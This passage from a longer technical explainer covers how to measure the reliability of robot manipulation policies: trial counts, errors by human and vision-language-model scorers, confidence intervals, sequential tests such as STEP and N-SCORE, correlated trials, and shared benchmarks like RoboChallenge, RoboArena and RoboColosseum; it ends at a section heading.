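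The success rates also depended on when a trial ended. Operators stopped a real trial when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously, or had made no progress for a while, whereas the simulator imposed a fixed time limit. The best policy turned the mug upright in 88% of real trials, but in only 50% when the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the same trials. The 88% figure might matter to a household that can wait, but a factory with a moving conveyor belt would need a success rate measured within a time limit.

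### How much published papers reveal

Few studies come close to this size. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, examined 113 papers on learned control of robot hands with several fingers. Only 70 of them stated how many trials they had run:

| What the paper stated | Papers |
|---|---|
| Trials per condition | 39 |
| Only a total across conditions | 24 |
| A count whose basis was unclear | 7 |
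| No count found | 43 |

Of the 89 papers that included tests on a real robot, 19 gave no trial count. Among the 39 papers that gave the number of trials per condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. With ten trials, one lucky success raises the measured success rate by ten percentage points.

Success criteria varied just as much. Abuelsamen found 98 papers with a criterion, and no two criteria were the same. One grasping paper required the robot to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. A third reported its results under two sets of thresholds, and the choice of thresholds could change the success rate of the same trials by nearly 20 percentage points.

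These figures probably make the field look somewhat worse than it is. Abuelsamen used a language model to help take notes on the papers, and the first pass found trial counts in only 55. Rechecking the notes found 15 more, which reduced the number of real-robot papers without a count from 34 to 19. Some counts may still have been missed, so 70 is best read as a minimum and 19 as a maximum. The sample is also weighted toward recent English-language preprints, and it excludes robots with simple two-fingered grippers, which appear in many tests of generalist policies. Researchers who use those grippers may report their trials better or worse.

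### When the scorer is wrong

People make scoring mistakes even with a good criterion. Barreiros and colleagues had a separate group recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials. The two sets of scores differed on success in 2.31% of cases and on individual rubric questions in 6.25%.

A scoring error of this size matters a great deal for a reliable robot but hardly at all for one that fails half the time. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of trials, and the scorer mislabels 1% of successes and 1% of failures. The recorded failure rate will be about 2%, and half of the recorded failures will really be successes. A second person can catch many of these mistakes by watching a recording of every apparent failure, which takes little time when failures are rare. Teams can also screen their scorers. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) required people who compared videos of simulated robots to first judge at least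 8 of 10 pairs correctly.

Human scoring is slow, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models instead. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts, about 1,600 from real robots and the rest from simulation. Each model received the robot's instruction and a video or set of images, then labeled the attempt a success or a failure. The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model labels correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

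The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. It reached 0.90 on one collection of real-robot videos but only 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks. Models generally did well when the outcome could be judged from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. They also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but one model's output described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.

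Newer models may well do better, since Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025. But the test left out some of the hardest cases. Several of the original datasets had a category for partial or nearly complete success, and Navasardyan and colleagues excluded those attempts as ambiguous. An automatic judge in a real evaluation would have to label such attempts.

Some automatic judges have much better published results. *SceneSmith* (2026), which generates simulated rooms, compared an automatic evaluator with human labels in 300 cases and found agreement in 299. The one disagreement was over a fruit that had landed on the edge of a plate. But 100 of the cases showed the scene before the robot had done anything, and the robots succeeded in only about 28 of the other 200. An evaluator that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people about 90% of the time. This agreement is still impressive,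 but it comes mostly from failures in four simple tasks.

### Correcting for an automatic judge

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of 10,000 trials, and an automatic judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures:

| | Labeled failure | Labeled success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 77 | 23 | 100 |
| Real successes | 2,277 | 7,623 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,354 | 7,646 | 10,000 |

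The apparent failure rate is about 23.5%, but only 3% of the trials labeled as failures actually failed. Almost all of the labeling errors are successful trials labeled as failures, because there are so many successes.

Judges with the same balanced accuracy can report different failure rates. A judge that recognized 95% of successes and 59% of failures would also score 0.77 but would report a failure rate of about 5.5% for the same robot. For a robot that failed half the time, it would report only 32%.

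If researchers know both shares, they can correct the result. Let f be the true failure rate, a the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures, and b the share of real successes that it labels as successes. The reported failure rate r is then

r = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − b)

and solving for f gives

f = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. In the example, it gives (0.2354 + 0.77 − 1) / 0.54 = 0.01, the correct failure rate.

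The formula fails when a + b equals 1, because the judge's labels are then unrelated to the outcomes. It is almost useless when the sum is close to 1. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, correctly labeled all 30 failures in one FailBench sample but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. At those error rates, an increase in the true failure rate from 1% to 10% would raise the reported rate only from 93.4% to 94.0%. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of their test cases were failures, so labeling every case a failure would have been about 80% accurate.

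A more common problem is that researchers don't know a and b precisely enough. Suppose they assume that the judge recognizes 77% of successes when the real share is 75%. The corrected failure rate is then 4.7% instead of 1%. If the real share is 79%, the formula gives a negative failure rate. Even if researchers knew both shares exactly and ran 1,000 trials, chance would still typically put the corrected rate off by about 2.5 percentage points.

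The shares also change from one test to another. Navasardyan and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on data from one robot project, but it averaged 0.69 on their wider collection. Gemini 3 Flash recognized 12 of the 30 failures in a set of kitchen videos in one run and 17 in another. Researchers therefore need to measure a and b on the robot and tasks they are testing, with a sample that people have scored carefully.

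An automatic judge can be more useful for ranking policies than for measuring their failure rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used GPT-5 to score videos that another neural network had generated from the actions of six policies. The resulting success rates correlated at 0.983 with those from real trials. That is good evidence about the ranking, but the rates themselves could still be inaccurate. If a judge correctly labelled the same share of successes for every policy, and the same share of failures, its reported rates would rise in a straight line with the true ones, however far off they were. With both shares at 77%, policies that failed 1% and 10% of the time would appear to fail 23.5% and 28.4% of the time.

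Human review is hard to avoid when a robot is reliable. A reviewer could watch all 2,354 labeled failures in the example and discard the 2,277 false ones, but would still miss the 23 real failures among the 7,646 trials labeled as successes. Only about one in 330 of those trials is a real failure, so a reviewer who checked a random 100 of them would probably find none.

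## What a small number of trials can establish

A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 90%. But a robot whose true success rate is 80% would succeed at least 18 times in 21% of such tests, and 14 times or fewer in another 20%. A tester could therefore report a failure rate of 10% or 30% for the same robot by chance alone.

These percentages come from treating each trial as an independent draw with an unknown success probability p, like the toss of a biased coin. The probability of s successes in n trials is

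P(s) = C(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to pick which s trials succeed. A tester knows s and n and wants p, so the calculation has to run backwards. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, set out what this requires. No trial may influence another, and the conditions may not drift between trials, as they do when the sun goes down during a test.

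### The interval around a success rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. One common choice, the Wilson interval, contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured success rate p̂, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

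For 18 successes in 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. A cruder formula, which uses the observed success rate in place of the true rate in the standard error, gives an impossible range of 77% to 103%.

The exact Clopper-Pearson interval uses the coin-toss formula directly. Its lower end, 68.3%, is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, 98.8%, is the rate at which 18 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. It is slightly wider than Wilson's interval because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is, while Wilson's is close to 95% on average but falls below it for some rates.

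Vincent and colleagues revived a rarely used bound that removes the excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the bound as tight as possible, but two testers with identical results will get different bounds. For 18 successes in 20 trials, the 95% lower bound on the success rate could be anywhere from 72% to 78%.

The Wilson interval narrows slowly as trials accumulate:

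| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 2% to 40% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 3% to 30% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 4% to 21% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 6% to 17% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 8% to 12% |

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on using language models to set up robot training, gives the interval for every possible result of ten trials. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of 28%.

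The interval is widest when the robot succeeds about half the time, so people planning a test usually prepare for that case. The margin on either side is then 1.96 / (2√(n + 3.84)). Abuelsamen calculates that a margin of 20 percentage points requires 21 trials, 15 points requires 39, 10 points requires 93, and 5 points requires 381. Halving the margin therefore requires about four times as many trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs only 10 trials per task and describes its results for single tasks as coarse indicators. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

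### Telling two policies apart

Suppose policy A succeeds in 12 of 20 trials (60%) and policy B in 16 of 20 (80%). Their Wilson intervals, 39% to 78% and 58% to 92%, overlap, but two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically clear. A better test is how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. Two policies that both succeed 70% of the time would differ by at least four successes in about 23% of such comparisons, so a researcher who accepts a 5% false-positive rate can't conclude that B is better.

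A researcher needs about 80 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60% and 80%. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% with the same probability takes about 356 trials of each. Fewer trials are enough when the difference is very large. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), the new method succeeded in 25 of 30 trials of a gear assembly task and the best alternative in 11, with intervals of 66% to 93% and 22% to 55%.

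### The same results as probabilities

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that a particular robot succeeds more than 80% of the time, which a confidence interval does not. The tester must first choose a *prior*, a distribution describing which success rates seemed plausible before the test. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot memory, uses a prior in which all rates are equally plausible. With that prior, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, after s successes in n trials is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), a standard curve over the values from 0 to 1.

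For 18 successes in 20, the posterior is Beta(19, 3). Its average is 86%, and its middle 95% runs from 70% to 97%, nearly identical to the Wilson interval. The posterior gives an 82% probability that the true success rate is above 80%, but only a 35% probability that it is above 90%.

The same method gives a 91% probability that policy B is better than policy A. This is consistent with the inconclusive test. An engineer choosing which policy to develop next might accept a 9% chance of picking the wrong one, but that is a high risk of error for a published claim.

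The choice of prior matters most when trials are few. If the tester's prior also includes an earlier version's 12 successes in 20 trials, the estimate after the new version succeeds in 18 of 20 falls from 86% to 74%. The lower estimate is sensible if the two versions behave alike, but misleading if engineers have since fixed the main fault.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Robot trials are slow, and people naturally watch the results as they come in. Suppose a team compares two equally good policies, checking for a significant difference after every ten trials and stopping if it finds one. Each check has a 5% chance of a false finding, but over ten checks the chance rises to about 19%, because the team stops the first time random variation produces a significant difference. If the team kept running trials and checking indefinitely, it would be certain to get a false finding eventually.

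The traditional remedy is to choose the number of trials in advance and test the results once. This wastes trials if the answer is obvious after 15 of a planned 50. And if the results are still inconclusive after 50, the team can't simply add another 50 and repeat the test.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP for success-or-failure results. The researchers first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable rate of false findings, such as 5%. Before the trials begin, software goes through every score the two policies could reach, such as 9 successes to 3 after 12 trials each, and marks those at which the researchers may stop and declare the new policy better.

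The software spreads the 5% allowance evenly over the planned trials. At each point, it marks as many stopping scores as it can without letting equally good policies reach one more often than the allowance permits. Two equal policies might both succeed 10% of the time or 50%, so the software checks many shared success rates and stays within the allowance for all of them. The same rule with the policies swapped covers the case where the old policy is better.

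Snyder, Hancock and their coauthors applied STEP to results from a robot folding a towel. Two versions of a policy had run 50 trials each, with success rates of 56% and 92%. STEP could have ended the test after 19 trials of each version. If the researchers had allowed up to 500 trials of each instead of 50, STEP would have needed 23, so raising the maximum adds few trials when the difference is large.

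Another pair of policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 attempts to put a carrot on a plate, and STEP was inconclusive. If those were the true rates, the researchers would have needed to allow for about 500 trials of each policy. The inconclusive result therefore isn't evidence that the two were equally good. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests.

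### Betting on the difference in scores

STEP only works with success or failure. N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced, also works with progress scores. It resembles a game in which a player bets against the claim that the new policy is no better than the old one:

1. The player starts with one unit of money, so X₀ = 1.
2. Before each pair of trials, the player chooses a stake ξ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
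3. The researchers run each policy once and score it from 0 to 1. The new policy gets r₁ and the old one r₀.
4. The player's money becomes Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).
5. If the money reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false findings, the researchers stop and declare the new policy better. If they reach the maximum number of trials first, they make no decision.

With α at 5%, the target is 20. Suppose the stake stays at 0.5 and each trial is scored as success or failure. The money grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, the player needs ten wins.

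The target of 1/α works because, when the new policy is no better, r₁ − r₀ is zero or negative on average, so no choice of stakes can raise the player's expected money above the original unit. If the player had more than a 1-in-20 chance of reaching 20 units, quitting at that point would give an expected return above one unit, which is impossible. The chance of a false finding is therefore at most 5%, however often the researchers check the results. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

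The stake affects only how quickly the test reaches a decision. A large stake makes the money grow faster while the new policy is ahead and shrink faster when it falls behind. N-SCORE adjusts the stake after each pair to suit the scores so far.

The 5% limit applies only to ideas that aren't real improvements, so the share of announced improvements that are false can be much higher than 5%. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 new ideas, of which ten are real improvements, and detects eight of the ten. If 5% of the other 90 also pass, the laboratory will announce four or five false improvements along with the eight real ones, so at least a third of the improvements it announces will be false.

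### How much early stopping saves

Snyder and colleagues tested N-SCORE on existing records that included over 4,500 real trials, from the Toyota Research Institute study and RoboArena. For the five long Toyota tasks, they calculated how many trials of each policy would have been enough to tell the broadly trained policy from the one trained on a single task:

| Task | N-SCORE with progress scores | STEP with success or failure |
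|---|---|---|
| Fit a bicycle rotor | Undecided after 50 | Undecided after 50 |
| Cut an apple | 29 | Undecided after 50 |
| Clean up litter | 36 | Undecided after 50 |
| Clear a counter | 16 | 23 |
| Set up breakfast | 12 | 15 |
| Total for both policies | 286 | 376 |

N-SCORE would have needed about 43% fewer trials than the 500 Toyota ran on these tasks, and 24% fewer than STEP. The paper's headline savings of up to 70% over fixed-size tests and 50% over success-or-failure tests come from simulated trials.

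An older betting method needed only 260 of the 500 real trials when it used progress scores, so N-SCORE's way of choosing stakes can't explain the savings on these tasks. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on the RoboArena data, where it separated all four policies with 1,419 trials. The older method used 1,881 and still couldn't separate two of the policies.

Progress scores speed up the decision because they use trials that would otherwise count as ties. If both policies fail, a success-or-failure test provides no evidence about which is better. With progress scores, if the new policy completed five of six steps and the old one completed two, a player with a stake of 0.5 gains 25%. But the test then compares average progress rather than failure rates.

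Early stopping also leaves less evidence about the failure rate. After 12 trials of each policy, researchers may know which is better at setting up breakfast but have little idea how often either fails. They can't use an ordinary Wilson interval, because the results influenced when the trials stopped. They need a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval that is usually wider but remains valid whenever they stop.

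Comparing many policies raises the chance of a false finding. Six policies make 15 pairs, and if 15 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one would be 54%. Researchers often divide the 5% among the pairs, but then every comparison needs more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes a pair's share of the 5% to the undecided pairs once its own result is clear, and chooses which policy to run next as results come in. This needed up to 50% fewer real trials than existing rigorous methods.

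### Matching the starting conditions

Running both policies from the same starting arrangements makes a comparison fairer and can reduce the number of trials needed. The usual test for such paired trials, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. If the policies are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds in such a pair.

Testing two policies on the same arrangements can reduce the number of trials needed, depending on how often the policies disagree, meaning that one succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that researchers need 93 unmatched trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. If the trials are matched and the policies disagree on 30% of arrangements, 57 pairs are enough, which reduces the total from 186 trials to 114. If they disagree on half,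 researchers need 96 pairs, or 192 trials, so matching saves no trials.

Even with perfectly matched trials, 12 versus 16 successes in 20 would not be enough to show that policy B is better. At best, B would win all four pairs on which the two policies disagreed. If the policies were equally reliable, each of those pairs would be a coin toss, and four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance.

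### A hundred trials on ten objects

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but tests often reuse the same objects, rooms and robots. If a robot drops a wet glass once, it will probably drop that glass again. *LEAF* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots directly, reran instances that the agents had failed. Two reruns of the same instance with the same level of feedback had the same outcome 90% of the time for the model Opus 5.5 and 72% of the time for Sonnet 5.5. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, but a second run adds less information the more often its outcome matches the first.

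Suppose a team tests several objects m times each. Let ρ be the correlation between two trials on the same object, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always have the same outcome. If a single trial has variance σ², the sum of m trials has variance mσ² from the trials themselves plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the links between them. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

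Correlation divides the effective number of trials by the expression in square brackets. With ten trials on each of ten objects and ρ = 0.3, the expression is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 trials give about as much information as 27 independent ones. If 90 of them succeed, the interval for the success rate is about 73% to 97%, instead of 83% to 94%. A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. At an average success rate of 90%, it means the success rates for individual objects have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

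More objects help far more than repeated trials on the same ones:

| Objects | Trials per object | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |

Repeating the test on the same ten objects can never give the team the equivalent of more than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent trials. This limit matters only if the team wants to generalize to other objects. If a warehouse handles exactly those ten products in equal numbers, every repeat is useful.

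Abuelsamen found 40 papers on robot hands that tested unseen objects, and half of those used ten objects or fewer. He recommends about 93 objects for a margin of error of ten percentage points. This number is cautious because it doesn't account for repeated trials on the same object. If the correlation between trials on the same object is 0.3, about 41 objects with five trials each would be enough, although that takes 205 trials instead of 93.

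*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) ran each policy 60 times per task on each of two robots that had supplied no training data, then calculated Wilson intervals from the 120 trials. If trials on the same robot had a correlation of 0.05, those 120 trials would be about as informative as 30 independent ones for predicting performance on other robots of that model.

Researchers can account for correlation between trials by resampling whole groups of them when calculating an interval. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), which examined how mirrors disrupt robot policies, used five room layouts per task and three runs per layout for most policies. It repeatedly resampled the layouts at random, keeping each layout's runs together, and measured how much the results varied. Because the tasks stayed fixed, the interval reflects uncertainty about new layouts of those tasks but not about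 new tasks.

### Conditions outside the sample

Confidence intervals, posteriors and sequential tests apply only to the conditions that the trials sampled. In one of the experiments used to test STEP, a robot tried to clean up a spill with a white towel beside a short blue mug, and succeeded in 80% of 50 trials. Treating those trials as independent gives a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded only 28% of the time.

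## Shared tests on physical robots

Success rates from two laboratories can't be compared if each chose its own tasks, objects and robot, even if both ran careful trials. A shared test removes some of these differences, and its organizers have to decide how many. A fixed set of tasks gives every team the same conditions, but it covers little and teams can train for it. The test covers far more when testers choose their own tasks, though nobody can then repeat it in the same form.

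### Standard objects, task boards and competitions

The simplest shared test is a set of objects that is the same in every laboratory. Researchers at Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley introduced the YCB set of household items and tools in 2015, so that laboratories could report results for the same mug or power drill. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed boards on which a robot inserts pegs, meshes gears and connects plugs. FurnitureBench, a furniture assembly test from 2023, also prescribed the robot, the workspace and the procedure (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, *RoboColosseum*, 2026). Each laboratory still had to build its own copy of the test and score its own trials.

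Competitions bring the robots to one place. At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, 23 teams sent robots through a course of disaster-response tasks, such as driving a vehicle and turning a valve. People guided the robots remotely over a poor connection, so this was not a test of autonomous policies. Each team had two runs and only the better one counted, which raises the apparent success rate, just as choosing the best take for a video does.

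Competitions now test learned policies. 智东西's *榜单之外* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a contest that Ant Group's robotics company held in Shanghai that November. Of 1,855 teams, 15 reached the final after a simulated round. The finalists all started with the same policy and the same type of robot, so the contest largely tested how well people could adapt a policy. They had 48 hours to adapt it to three tasks: sorting fruit and vegetables, boxing cosmetics, and sweeping rubbish off a table. The organizers supplied 647 demonstrations, but these left out some test objects, such as star fruit, so teams recorded their own. One team added more than a hundred and then did worse than in its first round, because the new demonstrations didn't match the tasks well.

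### Robots that teams share over the internet

*RoboChallenge* works like a permanent competition. The robotics company Dexmal and the AI company Hugging Face opened it in October 2025 with ten robots of four types. A team downloads up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task and trains a policy on them. It then runs the policy on its own computers and controls the robot over the internet. The team's software requests camera images and joint readings, and queues movements for the robot to carry out in order. Because the team never hands over the policy, it can enter one that is secret or hard to install elsewhere.

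The first set of tasks, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, including stacking bowls, plugging in a network cable and watering a plant. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 300 in all. A trial is worth up to ten progress points, minus half a point for each retry, and the organizers record success separately. A robot that needs many retries can therefore complete a task and still get a low score.

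The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes two tracks that teams can enter. In the specialist track, a team trains a separate policy for each task, while in the generalist track, one policy has to do all the tasks for a given type of robot. In the first results, specialist versions of π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of trials and generalist versions in about 18%. The generalist versions learned from only about 50 demonstrations per task, which may explain some of the gap.

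Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The specialist versions succeeded in all ten trials on three tasks, including stacking bowls and turning on a tap, and failed all ten on seven others, including wiping a table.

The result of a published comparison can depend on whether the baseline is a generalist or a specialist policy. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a success rate of 33.6% for its new policy on the 11 Table30 tasks for one type of arm, compared with 12.7% for π0.5. The 12.7% matches the generalist π0.5 in RoboChallenge's first results. The specialist versions of π0.5 averaged 40.9% on the same 11 tasks, which is higher than the new policy's score.

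By November 2026, according to 智东西, the best success rate on Table30 had risen from just over 40% to nearly 70%. The top score on any leaderboard is partly luck. If 20 policies each had a 50% chance of success in every one of 300 trials, their measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 would average about 55%. A rise of roughly 25 points is much too large to be this kind of luck, so policies did get better at these tasks.

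RoboChallenge's organizers can't check which policy a team is running. They acknowledge that a team in the generalist track could secretly switch between specialist policies or have a person control the robot. They rely on teams' honesty and encourage them to publish their code and policies. The organizers also reuse the same starting arrangements for every entrant, so a team could train for them. They had seen no sign of such training when the benchmark opened, but only five entries had been tested on all 30 tasks.

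### Cells that reset themselves

A person still has to put the objects back after each trial on a hosted robot. *AutoEval* (2025) automates this work for a few tasks. A team submits a policy to a queue, and the robot runs it without anyone present. A neural network then classifies each attempt as a success or failure from the camera image. A second policy undoes the task, for example by closing a drawer the tested policy opened. The system calls a person if the robot gets stuck or an object falls out of reach.

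One of these cells completed about 850 trials in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, with three human interventions. The results closely matched those of tests run by people. The developers opened two cells to the public.

This many trials would be enough to measure a fairly low failure rate. If a robot failed in 8 of 850 independent trials, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 2%. But with so few failures, a few mistakes by the automatic judge would distort the result. Errors in resetting can also affect the count. For example, a badly closed drawer gives the next trial an unusual start.

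The method also works only for tasks the robot can undo, such as closing a drawer or putting a toy vegetable in a basket, which rules out tasks like slicing an apple. Even 850 trials with one drawer provide little information about other drawers, for the same reason that repeated trials with one object provide little information about other objects.

### How RoboArena works

The organizers of *RoboArena* took the opposite approach and let the people running the trials choose the tasks. All of them used the same robot design, called DROID, which has a single arm on a movable table. A comparison has four steps:

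1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene, chooses a task and writes an instruction for the robot.
3. The evaluator runs the first policy until it finishes or runs out of time, restores the scene as closely as possible, and runs the second.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the one they prefer and explains the choice in words.

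The starting conditions have to match only within a pair, so evaluators can move the robot to another room for the next comparison. They earn a credit for each comparison they run and can use it to have their own policies tested by others. New policies first go to a trained evaluator, who can intervene quickly if the robot starts to do something dangerous.

Evaluators at seven institutions made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the accuracy of the resulting ranking, the organizers also had them run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison. The organizers then made a reference ranking from the average progress scores across all 4,284 trials. π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0 trained further on data from this type of robot, came first.

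RoboArena's ranking agreed with the reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and the ranking improved as evaluators added more.

The experiment's design favored RoboArena, though. The reference ranking came from the same tasks, rooms and evaluators as RoboArena's comparisons and included the trials from those comparisons, while the conventional test used different tasks. The result is good evidence that testing two policies per task can replace testing all seven, but weaker evidence that RoboArena would correctly predict which policy works best for somebody else.

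### From preferences to a ranking

Suppose evaluators prefer policy A to policy B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 60%. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired results, gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% preference for A over B means odds of 3 to 1, so A is ahead of B by ln 3, or about 1.10. B is ahead of C by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A is therefore ahead of C by about 1.50, which means odds of 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance that an evaluator would prefer A. This lets the model rank A against C even if nobody has compared them directly. Real results are rarely this consistent, so software calculates the strengths that make the recorded preferences most likely.

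The basic model treats all comparisons as if they involved the same task. But if a task is so hard that both policies fail, or so easy that both succeed, the evaluator's preference provides little information about which is better. RoboArena's organizers therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden types of task. Type t makes up a share ν_t of comparisons and has a difficulty τ_t. Each policy also has an offset ψ for each type, since one policy may be unusually good with drawers and another with cloth. The formula becomes

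P(A preferred to B) = Σ_t ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τ_t) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τ_t)]

For each type of task, the first σ term can be read as the chance that A succeeds, and the bracketed term as the chance that B fails. Suppose A has a strength of 1.10, B has a strength of 0, and all the offsets are 0. On tasks with a difficulty of 0, A succeeds 75% of the time and B 50%, so A alone succeeds in 37.5% of comparisons and B alone in 12.5%. On tasks with a difficulty of 4, A alone succeeds in about 5% and B alone in about 2%. A is still about three times as likely to win as B, but in 93% of comparisons both policies succeed or both fail. The software estimates the shares, difficulties and offsets from the preferences alone, without labels for the types of task. This version matched the reference ranking better than the basic model did.

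Neither version gives a failure rate. The basic model uses only differences in strength, so adding the same amount to every policy's strength doesn't change its predictions. If every policy became much more reliable, the ranking could stay the same.

The gap between two policies is just as uninformative about how often they fail. Suppose evaluators always prefer a policy that succeeds to one that fails, and ignore comparisons in which both do the same. If the outcomes are independent, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons in all three of these cases:

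| A's failure rate | B's failure rate | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 75% |

A leaderboard would show the same lead for A in every case, even though A is almost useless in the first and might be good enough to do paid work in the last.

### Free choice of tasks on a larger scale

RoboColosseum shows how far a policy's rank can diverge from its success rate. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models, choosing a new task for each comparison. RoboColosseum recorded progress and preferences, as RoboArena did, and also whether each policy succeeded.

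MolmoAct2 ranked highest of the five vision-language-action models in all six task categories. Against an average opponent, its expected score ranged from 58% to 77%, counting a tie as half a win. But it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks in each category, and no other system did better than 13% in any category, so a high ranking doesn't show that a policy is reliable.

These low success rates depend heavily on which tasks the operators chose. The operators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, and the systems together succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 but only 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. Although the tests took place at real sites, the operators didn't sample their tasks from the chores that people there wanted done.

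For their main ranking, Nguyen and colleagues model the chance of success as σ(θ − β), where θ is the policy's ability and β is the task's difficulty. They use the operators' ratings as a first estimate of β and adjust it to fit the results. The estimate falls if both policies succeed and rises if both fail. A ranking based only on preferences can't distinguish these two kinds of tie.

The operators almost never repeated a task, so nobody can check an individual result by running it again. Nguyen and colleagues instead split the sites into two random halves many times and ranked the policies separately in each half. For two types of robot, the two rankings put about 85% of policy pairs in the same order. For the SO-101, the cheapest robot, the figure was only 59%, compared with 50% expected from random orderings. Rankings from freely chosen tasks can therefore be reproducible, but evaluators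 need to check this for each type of robot.

The same project also included a test with five fixed tasks. Each of the five vision-language-action models learned from the same 100 human demonstrations per task, recorded with the test robot at the test site, and then had 25 trials per task. π0.5, which had ranked last of the five on the Franka arm with freely chosen tasks, came first with a success rate of 84%, while G0.5 fell from second place to last. Five policies are too few to establish a general pattern, and the two tests used different tasks and versions of the policies. Even so, the fixed-task ranking would have badly misled a buyer who wanted a robot to work without task-specific training.

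Training for a task didn't always help. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, the five policies completed none of the 625 trials. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder.

### RoboDojo and training for the test

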